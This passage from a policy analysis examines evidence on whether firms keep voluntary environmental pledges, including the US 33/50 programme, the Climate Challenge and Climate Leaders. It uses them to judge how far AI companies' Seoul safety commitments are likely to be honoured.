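Researchers can also study a few schemes closely instead of scoring many from published reports. NEAPOL, a research project funded by the European Commission, did this for twelve negotiated agreements in six European countries, on subjects ranging from the recycling of scrapped cars in Germany to emissions from Dutch power stations. Bracke's *New ways of governing environmental pollution from business* (2008) reprints the paper he and De Clercq wrote on the results.

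They scored each agreement on three dimensions. "Application" is whether the parties met the targets and their other obligations, such as reporting. "Impact" is whether the agreement led to a substantial improvement, judged by comparing the outcome with the earlier trend and allowing for other policies. "Resource development" is whether the agreement strengthened the resources available for later policy. Application is similar to the RSPB's achievement score. In scoring impact, they tried to account for what would have happened without the agreement, which the RSPB could not do for most of its schemes.

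NEAPOL's results, which the RSPB describes as mixed, are not a sound basis for a success rate. De Clercq and Bracke used the scores to rank the agreements and find out why some did better than others, and their sample was not random. According to the project's description on CORDIS, the EU's research database, the team planned to choose its cases at a workshop, probably from fields such as energy, packaging and chemicals.

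The project's findings about the better agreements are more useful. Bracke concludes that the two most important conditions were that the industry could act as a single body and that the government had another instrument ready in case the agreement failed. No single condition was necessary, and success depended on the combination. This gives some support to the RSPB's finding about legal backing, and it comes from researchers who looked into the circumstances of every case. But twelve agreements are too few to show how large the effect is.

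The same Ghent University centre avoided the problem of selection in *The Use of Voluntary Instruments for the Realisation of a Sustainable Development*, which covered 21 of the 26 negotiated environmental agreements Belgium had at the time. The researchers left out five that were too recent or that the parties had never signed, and grouped the rest into 13 cases. Even in this nearly complete national set, results were mixed. Some agreements reduced pollution or the use of harmful substances. The parties carried out others only partly or hardly at all, and still others brought no significant environmental gain even though the parties fulfilled them.

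Closer study doesn't always make up for poor records. When the European Environment Agency examined six agreements in the 1990s, it struggled to measure their effects because it lacked reliable information.

### Firms that never set the goal they promised

A firm can also break a pledge before it has set a target. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined this in *Climate Change* (2006), a report on two programmes that asked participants to set their own goals for greenhouse gas emissions.

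The Environmental Protection Agency's Climate Leaders program enrolled individual firms. Each agreed to measure its emissions, negotiate a reduction goal with the agency and report every year. The agency generally expected firms to set a goal within two years. By November 2005, 38 of the 74 participants (51%) had set one.

As with the Compact's expulsions, the raw figure uses the wrong denominator. The GAO's breakdown implies that 23 firms joined in 2004 or 2005, and most of these still had time to set a goal. Of the 51 that joined in 2002 or 2003, 33 (65%) had set one. The agency running the program caused some of the delay by not finishing its reporting guidelines until April 2004. It had not removed any firm for lack of progress.

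Setting a goal is also an easy test to pass, because the goals differed so much. General Electric promised to cut its total emissions by 1% between 2004 and 2012. Pfizer promised a 35% cut per dollar of revenue between 2000 and 2007. Roughly half of the 38 firms had intensity goals like Pfizer's, which measure emissions relative to output or revenue. A firm that cuts its emissions per dollar by 20% while its revenue grows by 40% has met a 20% intensity goal but emits 12% more than before. However, the agency compared each goal with a forecast for the firm's industry, and it expected many of the firms that met intensity goals to reduce their total emissions too.

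The Department of Energy oversaw the other programme, Climate VISION, which worked with trade groups. Of its 15 participants, 14 had a goal, 11 had completed a plan for measuring and reporting emissions, and five had reported any emissions. The success rate is therefore 93%, 73% or 33%, depending on which step is counted. The 33% is low partly because the department expected most groups to start reporting in 2006. The 93% overstates success because groups generally set their goal as they joined, and some brought one from an earlier programme. Some groups also said they would struggle to meet their goals without tax incentives or lighter regulation in return.

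The Climate Leaders figure is a useful comparison for Seoul because the Seoul companies also promised to write something of their own, a safety framework with thresholds. The American record suggests perhaps two thirds of firms complete such a step roughly on time when an agency helps them and nobody punishes delay.

### Initiatives launched at climate summits

More recent counts cover the initiatives that governments announce at the annual UN climate summits, often with companies as partners. *Ten Years of Paris Agreement* (Manimaran, Prasad and Sharma, 2025) examined 203 of the more than 475 launched since 2015. About 5% had achieved their stated goals. Another 39% published regular updates, and 32% showed some activity but published updates only sporadically. The remainder, over a fifth, had stalled or published nothing since their launch.

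The 5% figure is too low to use as a success rate, because about 53% of the initiatives had no clearly defined target. If all ten or so successes came from the 95 that did have one, the rate would be about 11%. More than a third of the initiatives were also less than two years old when the study came out, since the 2023 summit produced 46 and the 2024 summit about 30. But Manimaran and colleagues are too generous when they combine the 5% and the 39% into a group of initiatives that "show progress", because an initiative can publish regular updates without getting any closer to its target.

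It is also hard to tell whether an initiative has stopped work or only stopped publishing. The World Resources Institute (WRI) found that regular public reporting was still the exception. One reason, according to McPherson and Cecchi's *Can Voluntary Climate Initiatives Deliver Results?*, is that many country-led initiatives don't fit the categories for which the UN climate body requires reports.

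National governments are central to all 203 initiatives, so the results are weak evidence of how firms behave. But they do suggest that a sizeable minority of pledges launched at summits will become inactive within a few years.

### Why schemes and firms give different rates

The RSPB and the summit studies count schemes, while the Climate Leaders figure is based on a count of firms. The two methods can give very different rates for the same events.

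Suppose there are ten schemes. Nine have 10 members each, and in each of them, four members comply. The tenth has 210 members, of which 168 comply. If a scheme succeeds when more than half of its members comply, only one of the ten succeeds, even though 204 of the 300 firms (68%) comply. The results differ because counting schemes gives them all equal weight, although the largest has most of the firms and so dominates the overall compliance rate.

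The cut-off can also make the rate for schemes differ from the rate for firms. If 45% of members complied in every scheme, every scheme would score low by the RSPB's standard, although nearly half of the firms had kept their pledges.

When a scheme has one target for the whole industry, the success rate can instead be higher for schemes than for firms. Suppose ten firms jointly promise to cut emissions by 20%, and one of them produces 70% of the total. If that firm cuts its emissions by 30% and the other nine do nothing, the industry's emissions fall by 21% and the scheme meets its target. The success rate is then 100% for schemes and 10% for firms.

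The RSPB's achievement score measures the share of targets met in some schemes and the share of participants that complied in others, so readers can't treat its 36% as the chance that a given firm will keep a promise.

A minister who wants to know whether a pledge will solve the problem should start with the share of schemes that met their targets. For the Seoul commitments, the share of firms that kept their promises is more useful, because each company promised to act on its own models, and one company's restraint does not make up for another's lapse.

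The rate for schemes is still a useful first step towards a rate for firms. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of firms comply in schemes that work and 30% in schemes that don't. If 36% of schemes work, the expected share of compliant firms is 0.36 × 80% + 0.64 × 30%, or 48%. But no scheme in this example has a compliance rate near 48%. Firms in the same pledge tend to succeed or fail together, so a forecast for a single new pledge should allow for both outcomes, with the weaker one more likely.

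## Subtracting what firms would have done anyway

A firm can keep its pledge in full without changing its plans. If a factory has already ordered cleaner equipment, it can promise to cut its emissions, install the equipment and report success. Such a cut has no additionality. For a group of participants:

additionality = the change they made − the change they would have made if they had not signed

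Good records are enough to measure what firms did after signing a pledge. Nobody can observe what they would have done without signing, so researchers have to estimate it from other firms, from earlier years or from a statistical model of who joins.

What a firm would have done anyway depends on whether we imagine that it stayed out of an existing scheme or that the scheme never existed. Without the scheme, the government might have passed a stricter law, so a pledge can improve the conduct of every firm that signs and still leave the public worse off. Most studies compare firms while a scheme is running, so they estimate the effect of signing rather than the effect of having the scheme.

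### The 33/50 programme's head start

Economists have argued at length about whether the 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in February 1991, led firms to cut pollution more than they would have anyway. It covered 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. According to EPA's archived page *The 33/50 Program*, the goals were to cut national releases and transfers of these chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995.

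According to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011), the agency wrote to the chief executives of more than 8,000 companies. Roughly 1,300 companies joined, which together had produced over 60% of the 1988 emissions. They did not have to set a numerical target and faced no penalty for dropping out. For joining, they got favourable publicity, certificates and a chance to share technical information.

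The programme is unusually easy to study because manufacturers had to report their toxic releases every year to a federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not they joined. Although GAO's *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 audit, found it difficult to tell whether the reductions shown in the inventory were valid, firms could not withhold their figures for a bad year, as they can in most voluntary schemes.

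The EPA announced that the programme had reached its 50% goal in 1994, a year early. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, cite agency figures that put the total cut at 55% by 1995, with 72% of it coming after the programme began. So the other 28%, about 15 of the 55 percentage points, came before any firm had signed.

Arora and Cason, writing in Resources in 1994, give almost the same split. They found that releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 16% between 1988 and 1990. If the 1988 total is set at 100, releases were at 84 when the programme started and at 45 in 1995, a cut of about 46% from the programme's actual starting point. Releases fell by 21% between 1990 and 1991, to about 66 on the same scale. Industry had reached the 1992 goal by the end of the programme's first year, when many firms had only just received their invitations.

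The early baseline also affected who joined. As Bi and Khanna point out, a firm that had already cut its releases after 1988 could sign up and take credit for the reduction.

### Estimating the missing number

The simplest estimate of what participants would have done anyway is what non-participants did. *Is there Life after Death* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016) reports the EPA's own comparison, in which participants cut their releases by 51% and other firms by 38%. The difference is 13 percentage points, about a quarter of the participants' cut. By this estimate, participants' releases also ended 21% lower than they would otherwise have been, at 49% of their starting level instead of 62%. Most of the studies discussed below report effects in this second form, which gives a larger number than the difference in percentage points.

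This comparison assumes that participants would otherwise have behaved like everyone else, although the firms that joined were larger and more polluting. It is also very sensitive to which firms are included. Vidovic and Khanna give the cuts between 1991 and 1995 for several groups:

| Participants and non-participants compared | Participants' cut | Non-participants' cut | Gap (percentage points) |
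|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded firms in their sample (197 and 171) | 42.4% | 43.6% | −1.2 |
| All firms in the EPA's data (1,287 and 6,143) | 41.8% | 30.4% | 11.4 |
| Plants owned by the 197 participating firms (126 and 1,908) | 46.3% | 42.8% | 3.5 |
| Plants owned by all participating firms (1,060 and 5,751) | 52.3% | 39.5% | 12.8 |

The participating firms look much the same in the first two rows. The gap changes because publicly traded non-participants cut their releases far more than non-participants in general. This may be because large, well-known firms were under pressure to cut whether or not they had signed. If so, part of the gap in the comparison with all firms comes from being well known rather than from the programme.

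Comparing participants with non-participants can also understate the programme's effect. Arora and Cason found that both groups reduced the targeted chemicals faster after the programme's launch. They attributed this to the programme, which they thought had made safer substitutes easier to obtain, even for firms that never joined. If they are right, subtracting the non-participants' reductions removes part of what the programme achieved.

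A before-and-after comparison needs no second group of firms because it assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. Releases fell 16% between 1988 and 1990, or about 8% a year. At that rate, releases in 1995 would have been 46% below their 1988 level. They were actually 55% below it, so by this method the programme accounts for nine percentage points of the fall.

But two years are too few to establish a trend. Hoang and colleagues' data, which weight each chemical by its toxicity, show releases roughly flat from 1988 to 1989 and not falling until the following year. If the whole 16% drop came in that one year and releases had kept falling at that pace, they would have been 65% below the 1988 level by 1995, and the programme would appear to have slowed the decline.

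Other rules changed at about the same time. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, was phasing out two of the 17 chemicals. Bi and Khanna report that these two made up about 14% of releases in 1988 and that their releases fell by 86% during the programme, while releases of the other 15 fell by 40%. The two chemicals accounted for roughly a quarter of the total decline. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act covered all 17, so firms expected binding limits later and had a reason to start cutting early.

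Arora and Cason instead compared the 17 targeted chemicals with toxic chemicals that the programme did not cover. Between 1988 and 1990, releases of the other chemicals fell by 24% and releases of the targeted ones by 16%. In 1991, the programme's first year, releases of the other chemicals fell by 8% and releases of the targeted ones by 21%. This is some of the better evidence that something changed for the targeted chemicals that year, but it can't separate the programme's effect from the effects of the new air pollution law and the ozone treaty.

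The third approach is to model who joins, as Berliner and Prakash did for the Global Compact. Researchers compare firms using an instrument, a factor that made joining more likely but had no other connection with later emissions. For 33/50, researchers often use the EPA's first round of invitations, which went to about 600 firms. Arora and Cason report that up to 60% of these firms joined, compared with under 15% of those invited later.

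The instrument works only if the first 600 firms would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest, and researchers disagree about how the EPA chose them. Hoang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the agency took them from *Fortune* magazine's ranking of top companies, without selecting them for their emissions. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017), by the same three researchers, says the agency chose firms by how much of the targeted chemicals they released. Vidovic and Khanna also say that the first invitations went to the largest polluters. If so, the invited firms probably had more scope to cut emissions and more campaigners watching them, so they might have cut more than the rest even without the programme. McGuire and colleagues adjust for each parent firm's emissions in 1990, which partly solves this problem.

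The results also suggest that the instrument captures something other than the effect of joining. Using it, Hoang and colleagues found that joining reduced releases by 66% during the programme and by more than 90% afterwards. A difference-in-differences comparison of the same plants showed a 25% reduction during the programme. Berliner and Prakash's instrument had the same problem.

### The dispute over 33/50

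Two economists named Khanna took part in this dispute, generally on opposite sides. Madhu Khanna worked with Lisa Damon and later with Xiang Bi, and Neha Khanna worked with Martina Vidovic.

*EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) corrected for which chemical firms chose to join and found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993.

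Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises*, studied 19 industry groups with data extended to 1995 and concluded that emissions fell because of a trend independent of the program. According to Bi and Khanna's review, the effect found earlier disappeared once Vidovic and Khanna accounted for cuts made before the launch and for time effects, which are yearly adjustments for changes that affected all firms' emissions at once.

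No firm participated before 1991, and many did afterwards. If emissions were falling everywhere, releases will have been lower when firms were participants, and a model without yearly adjustments will include some of the general decline in its estimate of the programme's effect.

But Bi and Khanna report that Innes and Sam also adjusted for time effects, in a broad set of manufacturing firms, and still found that participants reduced their releases significantly. The two studies use different samples and models, and it isn't clear which difference explains their different findings.

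A bigger problem, according to Bi and Khanna, was that these studies counted a whole firm as participating even if it had enrolled only one of its plants. In Bi and Khanna's data, the participating firms owned 5,832 plants, but only 1,033 (18%) had joined. Suppose each plant that joined cut its releases by ten percentage points more than it otherwise would have, and the others did nothing extra. If all plants were the same size, the firms' total releases would fall by only about two extra percentage points, which a study could easily miss.

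Bi and Khanna therefore used records of which plants had joined. In their 2008 draft, participating plants reduced their releases at an annual rate 35% higher than the others, and the effect extended beyond the two ozone-depleting chemicals. The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012), again found significantly faster reductions among participants. When Bi and Khanna used firm-level participation instead, the effect was weaker, as they had expected.

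Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 study also used plant-level records but found no programme effect. Their main analysis included only plants whose parent firms had signed, comparing 126 that had made their own commitment with 1,908 that had not. They limited the sample in this way to exclude the effect of the publicity a firm gained by joining, which benefited all of its plants.

This design estimates what a plant's own commitment added after its parent firm had signed, which could be nothing even if the parent's pledge had a large effect. Vidovic and Khanna reason that a firm that signed would have to cut its combined emissions to keep its word, even if none of its plants made a separate commitment. Some plants in the comparison group may therefore have been cutting emissions because of the pledge.

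The main estimates are also much less precise than "no effect" suggests. In the three models, the estimated releases of plants that made a commitment were 43%, 41% and 57% lower than they would have been without it. Only the third estimate is statistically significant, though the paper's conclusion says that participation was not associated with a decline in any of the models. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about 75% lower to 29% higher. These results neither establish that the programme worked nor rule out a large effect.

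Vidovic and Khanna's stronger evidence comes from a larger sample of 8,583 plants, including those whose parent firms had not signed. None of their models showed a significant effect in this sample. When they applied Bi and Khanna's method to their own data, participants appeared to have increased their releases, although the result was significant only at the 10% level. The other main difference is that Vidovic and Khanna's yearly adjustments showed a significant general decline over time, while Bi and Khanna's did not. Neither study could observe this general trend directly, and attributing less of the decline to it leaves more to attribute to the programme.

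Hoang and colleagues used the largest sample, about 20,000 plants, and their difference-in-differences estimate is a 25% reduction during the programme. The estimate assumes that participants and non-participants were on the same path before 1991. The paper's graphs suggest that they were, but cover only three years. Vidovic and Khanna found, in the larger of their samples, that plants which had already reduced their releases before the launch were more likely to join. If those plants would have kept cutting faster than others anyway, the 25% is too high. A model that allows each year's emissions to depend on the previous year's gave much weaker effects in Hoang and colleagues' data, but it failed a statistical test of its validity.

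The programme probably reduced participants' releases by between nothing and about a quarter. At the upper end, participants would have ended at 65% of their 1988 level without the programme instead of 49%, so the programme would account for about 16 points of their 51-point cut. This calculation is rough because Hoang and colleagues weighted releases by toxicity and the EPA did not. Even so, most of the cut participants reported would probably have happened anyway.

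### What lasted after 1995

The EPA ended the programme in 1995, but the inventory continued, so researchers could check whether participants went back to their earlier practices. They disagree about this too. McGuire and colleagues report that Bi and Khanna's 2012 study found no effect on emissions immediately after the programme ended, but according to an earlier review by Bi and Khanna, Innes and Sam found a significant reduction between 1996 and 1998.

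Hoang and colleagues followed plants until 2013. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that participants' releases of the targeted chemicals were 33% lower in 1996–2004 and 28% lower in 2005–2013 than they would otherwise have been. Neither figure is statistically different from the 25% found during the programme. One interpretation is that a plant that has replaced a toxic solvent has little reason to go back to it.

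The results for other toxic chemicals make this interpretation less convincing. Participants also released less of the chemicals that 33/50 did not cover: 10% less during the programme, 26% less in the following nine years and 58% less after that. Hoang and colleagues think that efforts to reduce the 17 targeted chemicals spilled over to the rest. Some spillover is plausible, but it would be odd for a short programme to have its largest effect a decade or more after it closed, on chemicals it did not target. A simpler explanation is that the plants that joined were becoming cleaner faster than other plants for reasons unrelated to the programme. If so, that probably explains part of the result for the targeted chemicals too.

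There is better evidence about how participants cut pollution. The EPA wanted plants to create less waste in the first place, and *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* found that participants were 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that did this. McGuire and colleagues found that participants also did more recycling, energy recovery and waste treatment during the programme. After it ended, only the increases in recycling, recovery and treatment lasted, and participants relied increasingly on treatment, the method the EPA liked least. The programme specified how much pollution to cut but not how, and firms seem to have kept the methods that suited them.

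### Estimates from many programmes

Even a well-studied programme is a weak basis for a general rate. In a 2008 meta-analysis, Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of American programmes and found no overall evidence that participants had improved their environmental performance more than non-participants. Pooling reduces the influence of chance, but it can't remove an error that the studies share. For example, if firms with bad prospects tend to join and none of the studies corrects for this, the pooled average will be precise but misleading.

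Morgenstern and Pizer took a different approach, which they summarise in Resources (2007). They commissioned case studies of programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan and compared the estimated effects, each measured against what participants would otherwise have done. The effects ranged from zero to 28%, the figure for the 33/50 programme. The other programmes all dealt with energy or climate change, and their effects were below 10% and typically closer to 5%.

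The British case shows that firms can meet their targets while doing little they would not have done anyway. From 2001, the government gave firms an 80% rebate on a new energy tax if they accepted targets for their energy use or emissions. *Scoping Review of Evaluations of Voluntary Agreements Between Government and Business* (Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues, 2012) reports a compliance rate of 88% in the first period. But a firm that missed its target could make up the difference by buying emission credits. If the targets had been hard to meet, many firms would have wanted credits and the price should have risen. Morgenstern and Pizer report low prices and few trades, which suggests that the targets required little more than firms were already going to do.

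Evaluators estimated that Denmark's carbon-tax rebate scheme produced reductions of 2% to 8%. Morgenstern and Pizer distrust the upper figure because it comes from a study of only a few firms. In Japan, members of the main business federation, the Keidanren, were on track to bring their greenhouse gas emissions back to the 1990 level by 2010. But the economy had slowed in the early years of the plan, so it was hard to tell whether they had done more than they would have without it.

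Morgenstern and Pizer offer some reasons why the toxics programme may have done better. Toxic releases harm people nearby, so there is local pressure to reduce them. Firms also pay for energy, so they have a reason to save it with or without a pledge. More generally, if a promised action saves money, the firm would probably have taken it eventually, and the pledge can at most have brought it forward.

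The gap between Darnall and Sides's null result and a typical effect of 5% is smaller than the disagreement over 33/50 alone. It seems reasonable to expect a pledge to change participants' outcomes by between zero and 10%, and to require specific evidence for anything higher. Much more research is now available, but *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective* (2024), which pools 103 studies of 23 programmes, still describes research on their effectiveness as inconclusive. Careful comparisons are also scarce in neighbouring fields. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* found 37 relevant studies of certification schemes. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found a benefit.

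An average effect also doesn't show how many firms changed. A 5% reduction across 100 firms with equal emissions could mean that every firm cut its emissions by 5%, or that ten firms cut theirs by half and the other 90 did nothing. Estimating the share of firms or promises that made a difference requires another method.

### Sorting promises by what was already under way

An evaluator can check whether each promised action had started, or was already planned, before the firm signed. This requires only documents, not a comparison between firms, so it can work for pledges with no measurable outcome and for industries where nearly every firm has joined.

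Bryden and colleagues describe an Australian example, the Greenhouse Challenge, which began in 1995. Businesses chose their own actions to reduce greenhouse gas emissions and could use a logo in their marketing. The scheme included independent verification, which can confirm that a firm did what it promised but not that it acted because of the promise. Most of the projects were either cheap ones that paid for themselves quickly or ones that the businesses would have carried out anyway.

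England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, which the government launched in March 2011, carried a similar risk. Companies and other organisations signed pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. Each had to accept at least one collective pledge, which a group of partners had agreed. They could also propose individual pledges, which the Department of Health and the chair of the relevant group had to approve. A company could therefore propose something it had already decided to do.

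Bryden and colleagues wrote their review to help plan an evaluation of the deal. Cécile Knai, a co-author of the review, later led studies comparing the partners' published plans and progress reports with the pledges they had signed. Her team judged that most actions under the food and alcohol pledges were already under way or would probably have happened anyway.

Judgements like these are best reported as a range. Suppose an evaluator examines 100 promised actions and finds that 50 had clearly begun before the pledge, 20 were clearly new and the records for the other 30 are ambiguous. The share of new actions is then between 20% and 50%. Reporting only 20% would count every ambiguous case against the firms.

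An evaluator who sorts actions into new and already planned can credit a pledge with too much or too little. Firms write the documents, and they have a reason to present old plans as new. But a firm may also start work early because it knows the government is preparing a pledge, and an evaluator who looks only at dates would wrongly dismiss that work. Counting actions also gives a poster in a staff canteen the same weight as a new recipe for a best-selling product.

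The bigger difficulty is that firms may have taken an action without the pledge, even if they began it after signing. Sorting the 33/50 reductions by date would remove only the 28% that came before the launch and count the other 72% as new. The EPA's own comparison with non-participants, which is generous to the programme in some respects, implies that only about a quarter of the participants' cut was additional. Unless the evaluator also knows what firms had planned, the share of actions that started after signing is better treated as an upper limit on additionality than as an estimate.

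## Separating reluctant signatories from willing ones

Follow-through rates and estimates of additionality are usually averages over every firm that signed, so they can be badly wrong for a particular firm, especially one that never wanted to sign.

Suppose 100 firms sign a pledge, 75 of them willingly and 25 reluctantly. If 60 of the willing firms and five of the reluctant ones keep it, the overall rate is 65%. But the rate is 80% for willing firms and 20% for reluctant ones, so anyone who applied the overall rate to a reluctant firm would overestimate its chance of keeping the pledge by 45 percentage points. The overall rate would also be different for a new pledge with a different mix of firms. If half the firms were reluctant, the same two rates would give 50%.

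The pledge may explain little of the willing firms' better record. If 50 of the 60 that kept it had already planned to act when they signed, the pledge changed what the other ten did. Reluctant firms follow through less often, but they are less likely to have had such plans, so when they do follow through, it is more likely to be because of the pledge.

### Signs of reluctance

A reluctant signatory is a firm that signed late or under pressure and had made little effort of its own on the issue before the pledge. Outsiders can rarely observe what a firm's managers wanted, so they must infer it from records.

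A firm that signs only to avoid standing out will probably sign late, and the date of signing is the easiest record to check. American electric utilities faced this kind of pressure to join the Climate Challenge, a programme in which they promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. According to Delmas and Montes-Sancho, about nine months after the launch a campaign group listed one utility, Virginia Power, among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

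But firms also sign late for ordinary reasons, such as slow internal approval or a late invitation. Of the 18 Climate Challenge agreements counted as late, seven were signed at the end of 1995, only months after the March launch. Early signing doesn't prove enthusiasm either. The Department of Energy suggested that participants might later receive credit for their cuts under an emissions trading system, so a utility that had already made cuts had a reason to register them quickly.

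Low earlier investment suggests that a firm did not consider the problem worth spending money on, but it can also mean that the firm still has cheap improvements available, which would make the pledge easier to keep. The available records may also not match the promise well. For the Climate Challenge, the measure of earlier effort was spending on air pollution controls such as scrubbers and cleaner-burning fuels, which mostly target sulphur and soot rather than carbon dioxide.

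A firm with weak ties to the group that founded a pledge had less say in its terms and faces less pressure from its peers. Researchers often measure these ties by trade association membership, which is crude when most firms belong, as 78% did in the Climate Challenge data. Firms with strong ties may also have helped write terms they could easily meet, which would partly explain their good record.

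None of these signs is reliable alone. A firm that signed late, had invested little and had no part in founding the pledge is a much clearer case of reluctance than one that only signed late.

### The Climate Challenge

In 1993, President Clinton promised to return American greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. His administration was considering tradable emission limits, and the electricity industry wanted to show that it could cut emissions without them. The industry's trade associations signed a memorandum with the Department of Energy in 1994, and utilities then signed individual agreements.

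*Can Voluntary Environmental Program Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (Heo, Krutilla and Good, 2009) lists six kinds of commitment a utility could choose from. The most demanding included cutting its emissions below their 1990 level, but a utility could also simply contribute to an industry initiative. Participants had to report every year, but they faced no penalty for missing their commitments and could leave at any time.

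Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large investor-owned utilities, which produced 61% of American electricity between 1995 and 2000. They classed 62 as early joiners, which had helped negotiate the programme's rules and signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995. Another 21 joined later, and 49 never joined.

They used a two-stage model to account for utilities choosing whether to join. The first stage used each utility's characteristics to estimate the probability that it would join early, join late or not join. The second stage related those probabilities, rather than the utility's actual status, to its carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity between 1996 and 2000. It adjusted for other influences, including the share of electricity from fossil fuels, the age of the generating units and mergers.

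In the first stage, utilities that had spent more on pollution controls were more likely to join early than late. Late joiners had spent less even than utilities that never joined. Members of the main trade association had roughly twice the odds of joining early rather than late, and utilities among the four largest sellers in their state had more than three times the odds.

The second stage gave these estimates, in tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, with standard errors in brackets:

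| Group, compared with non-participants | Pooled model | Random-effects model |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | −0.132 (0.110) | −0.055 (0.152) |
| Early joiners | −0.544 (0.127) | −0.486 (0.180) |
| Late joiners | 0.056 (0.171) | 0.194 (0.223) |

The pooled model treats every yearly observation as separate. Statistical tests favoured the random-effects model, which allows for lasting differences between utilities. In both models, only the early joiners' estimate is statistically significant, so Delmas and Montes-Sancho call the late joiners' cooperation symbolic.

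The estimated effect on early joiners is too large to take literally. In the paper's example, a utility that emitted the national average of 0.69 tons in 1996 would emit 0.204 tons in 2000 if it joined early. The paper reports this as a 14.1% decrease, but that figure is the total decrease of 70% divided by five years. A utility that relied on coal could hardly have cut its emission rate by 70% in that time without closing most of its coal plants.

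One likely reason is that the model compares emissions levels during the programme, not how much each utility's emissions changed from their level before it. If the kind of utility that joined early was already cleaner, part of that difference could look like an effect of joining. The method also assumes that a state's politics affected emissions only by influencing which utilities joined, but a state with greener politics can push its utilities towards cleaner power in many other ways.

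The result for late joiners is uncertain for a different reason, which is that there were only 21 of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 tons below non-participants to 0.63 tons above. Late joiners may have done nothing, but the data are also compatible with an effect half as large as the one estimated for early joiners.

Late joiners also explain the weak overall result less well than the paper suggests, since they made up only a quarter of the participants. Weighting the two random-effects estimates, for early and late joiners, by the number of utilities gives an average of about −0.31, while the model for all participants gives −0.055. This gap is just within the margin of error, and the two models define participation differently, but the gap is another reason to doubt the size of the early joiners' effect.

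Other studies of the Climate Challenge also found little overall effect. Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider published the first in 2000, using data from 1995 to 1997 on 41 utilities east of the Rocky Mountains. Participants did not cut emissions significantly more than non-participants, and according to Heo and colleagues, the utilities that pledged larger cuts increased their emissions more than non-participants did. Because the study covered few utilities and only the programme's early years, it is weak evidence that ambitious pledges were insincere, but it suggests that an ambitious pledge is a poor sign of willingness.

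Heo and colleagues followed 358 power plants from 1990 to 2006, using a model that compares each plant with its own record. Plants whose owners had joined switched to cleaner fuels during the programme, but their emissions per unit of electricity did not fall relative to other plants until after it ended. Their total emissions rose throughout. If three quarters of the participating utilities had cut their emission rates by anything close to 70%, this study should have found a clear drop while the programme was running.

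So the Climate Challenge gives fair evidence that early and late joiners differed before they signed, and weaker evidence that they behaved differently afterwards.

### Pressure is not the same as reluctance

Firms that sign a pledge early may be responding to pressure rather than signing willingly. In the Climate Challenge, the early joiners were under more political pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress had stronger environmental voting records, and they spent more on dealings with regulators. On both measures, late joiners did not differ significantly from utilities that never joined.

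This weakens the case that willingness explains the results. The early joiners may have done more because they cared more, or because regulators and legislators were watching them. Delmas and Montes-Sancho lean towards the second explanation, together with the earlier investment, but their data cannot separate the two explanations.

A forecast should consider what would relieve the pressure on a firm. A state regulator who wants lower emissions can keep pressing a utility after it signs, while a campaign group that only lists non-members can't press it any further once it joins. An outsider should therefore not expect less of a firm just because it signed under pressure. The worrying case is a firm that had made little effort before and was pressed only to sign.

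Willing signatories may not discipline firms that take part only symbolically. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that early joiners may tolerate these firms because a visible split could bring down the agreement, and early joiners have the most to lose if it fails.

### Early and late joiners in 33/50

The 33/50 programme shows a similar split. In their 2008 draft, Bi and Khanna estimated the programme's effect on the yearly change in the logarithm of releases, separating plants that joined in 1991, the first year, from those that joined later. The estimate was −0.882 and statistically significant for the 1991 joiners, but 0.184 and not significant for the later ones.

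The split appeared both for the two ozone-depleting chemicals and for the other 15. The result for late joiners is more precise than in the Climate Challenge. Its 95% confidence interval rules out a yearly reduction of more than about 9% beyond what other plants achieved.

The estimate for early joiners is again far too large. An effect of −0.882 in each of five years would leave a plant's releases about 99% lower than they would otherwise have been, but the EPA's figures show that participants cut their releases by only about half from 1988 to the end of the programme. The draft is also marked as preliminary. It is reasonable to conclude from it that early joiners probably did more, but to disregard its estimate of how much more.

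Joining late is a poorer sign of reluctance here, because the EPA sent its invitations in five rounds between January 1991 and 1994. About 140 of the participating companies were in rounds that began only in July 1992, so they could hardly have joined in 1991, however keen they were. Bi and Khanna point out that these later groups tended to be smaller polluters, while the firms in the first round had more publicity to worry about. The difference between early and late joiners may therefore partly reflect how much they polluted.

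### Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative

Ohio offers a different comparison because the state invited particular plants, so the researchers could see which ones refused. Ohio regularly ranked among the most polluted states in the federal inventory of toxic releases, and the bad publicity led its environmental agency to start the Tox-Minus Initiative. In September 2007, the agency invited 100 of the state's largest polluters to join and gave them a month to reply. Forty-four accepted, and nine other plants volunteered without a formal invitation. Each plant chose its own five-year goal. In return, it received public recognition, technical advice and a promise that the advisers would not share what they learned with inspectors.

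Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, studied 48 of the 53 participants. These plants' average toxic air emissions fell by 69% between 2003 and 2012, compared with 63% at the 264 plants in the study that did not join. The drop was 56% at 48 non-participants that the researchers had matched to the participants on earlier emissions, inspections and type of plant.

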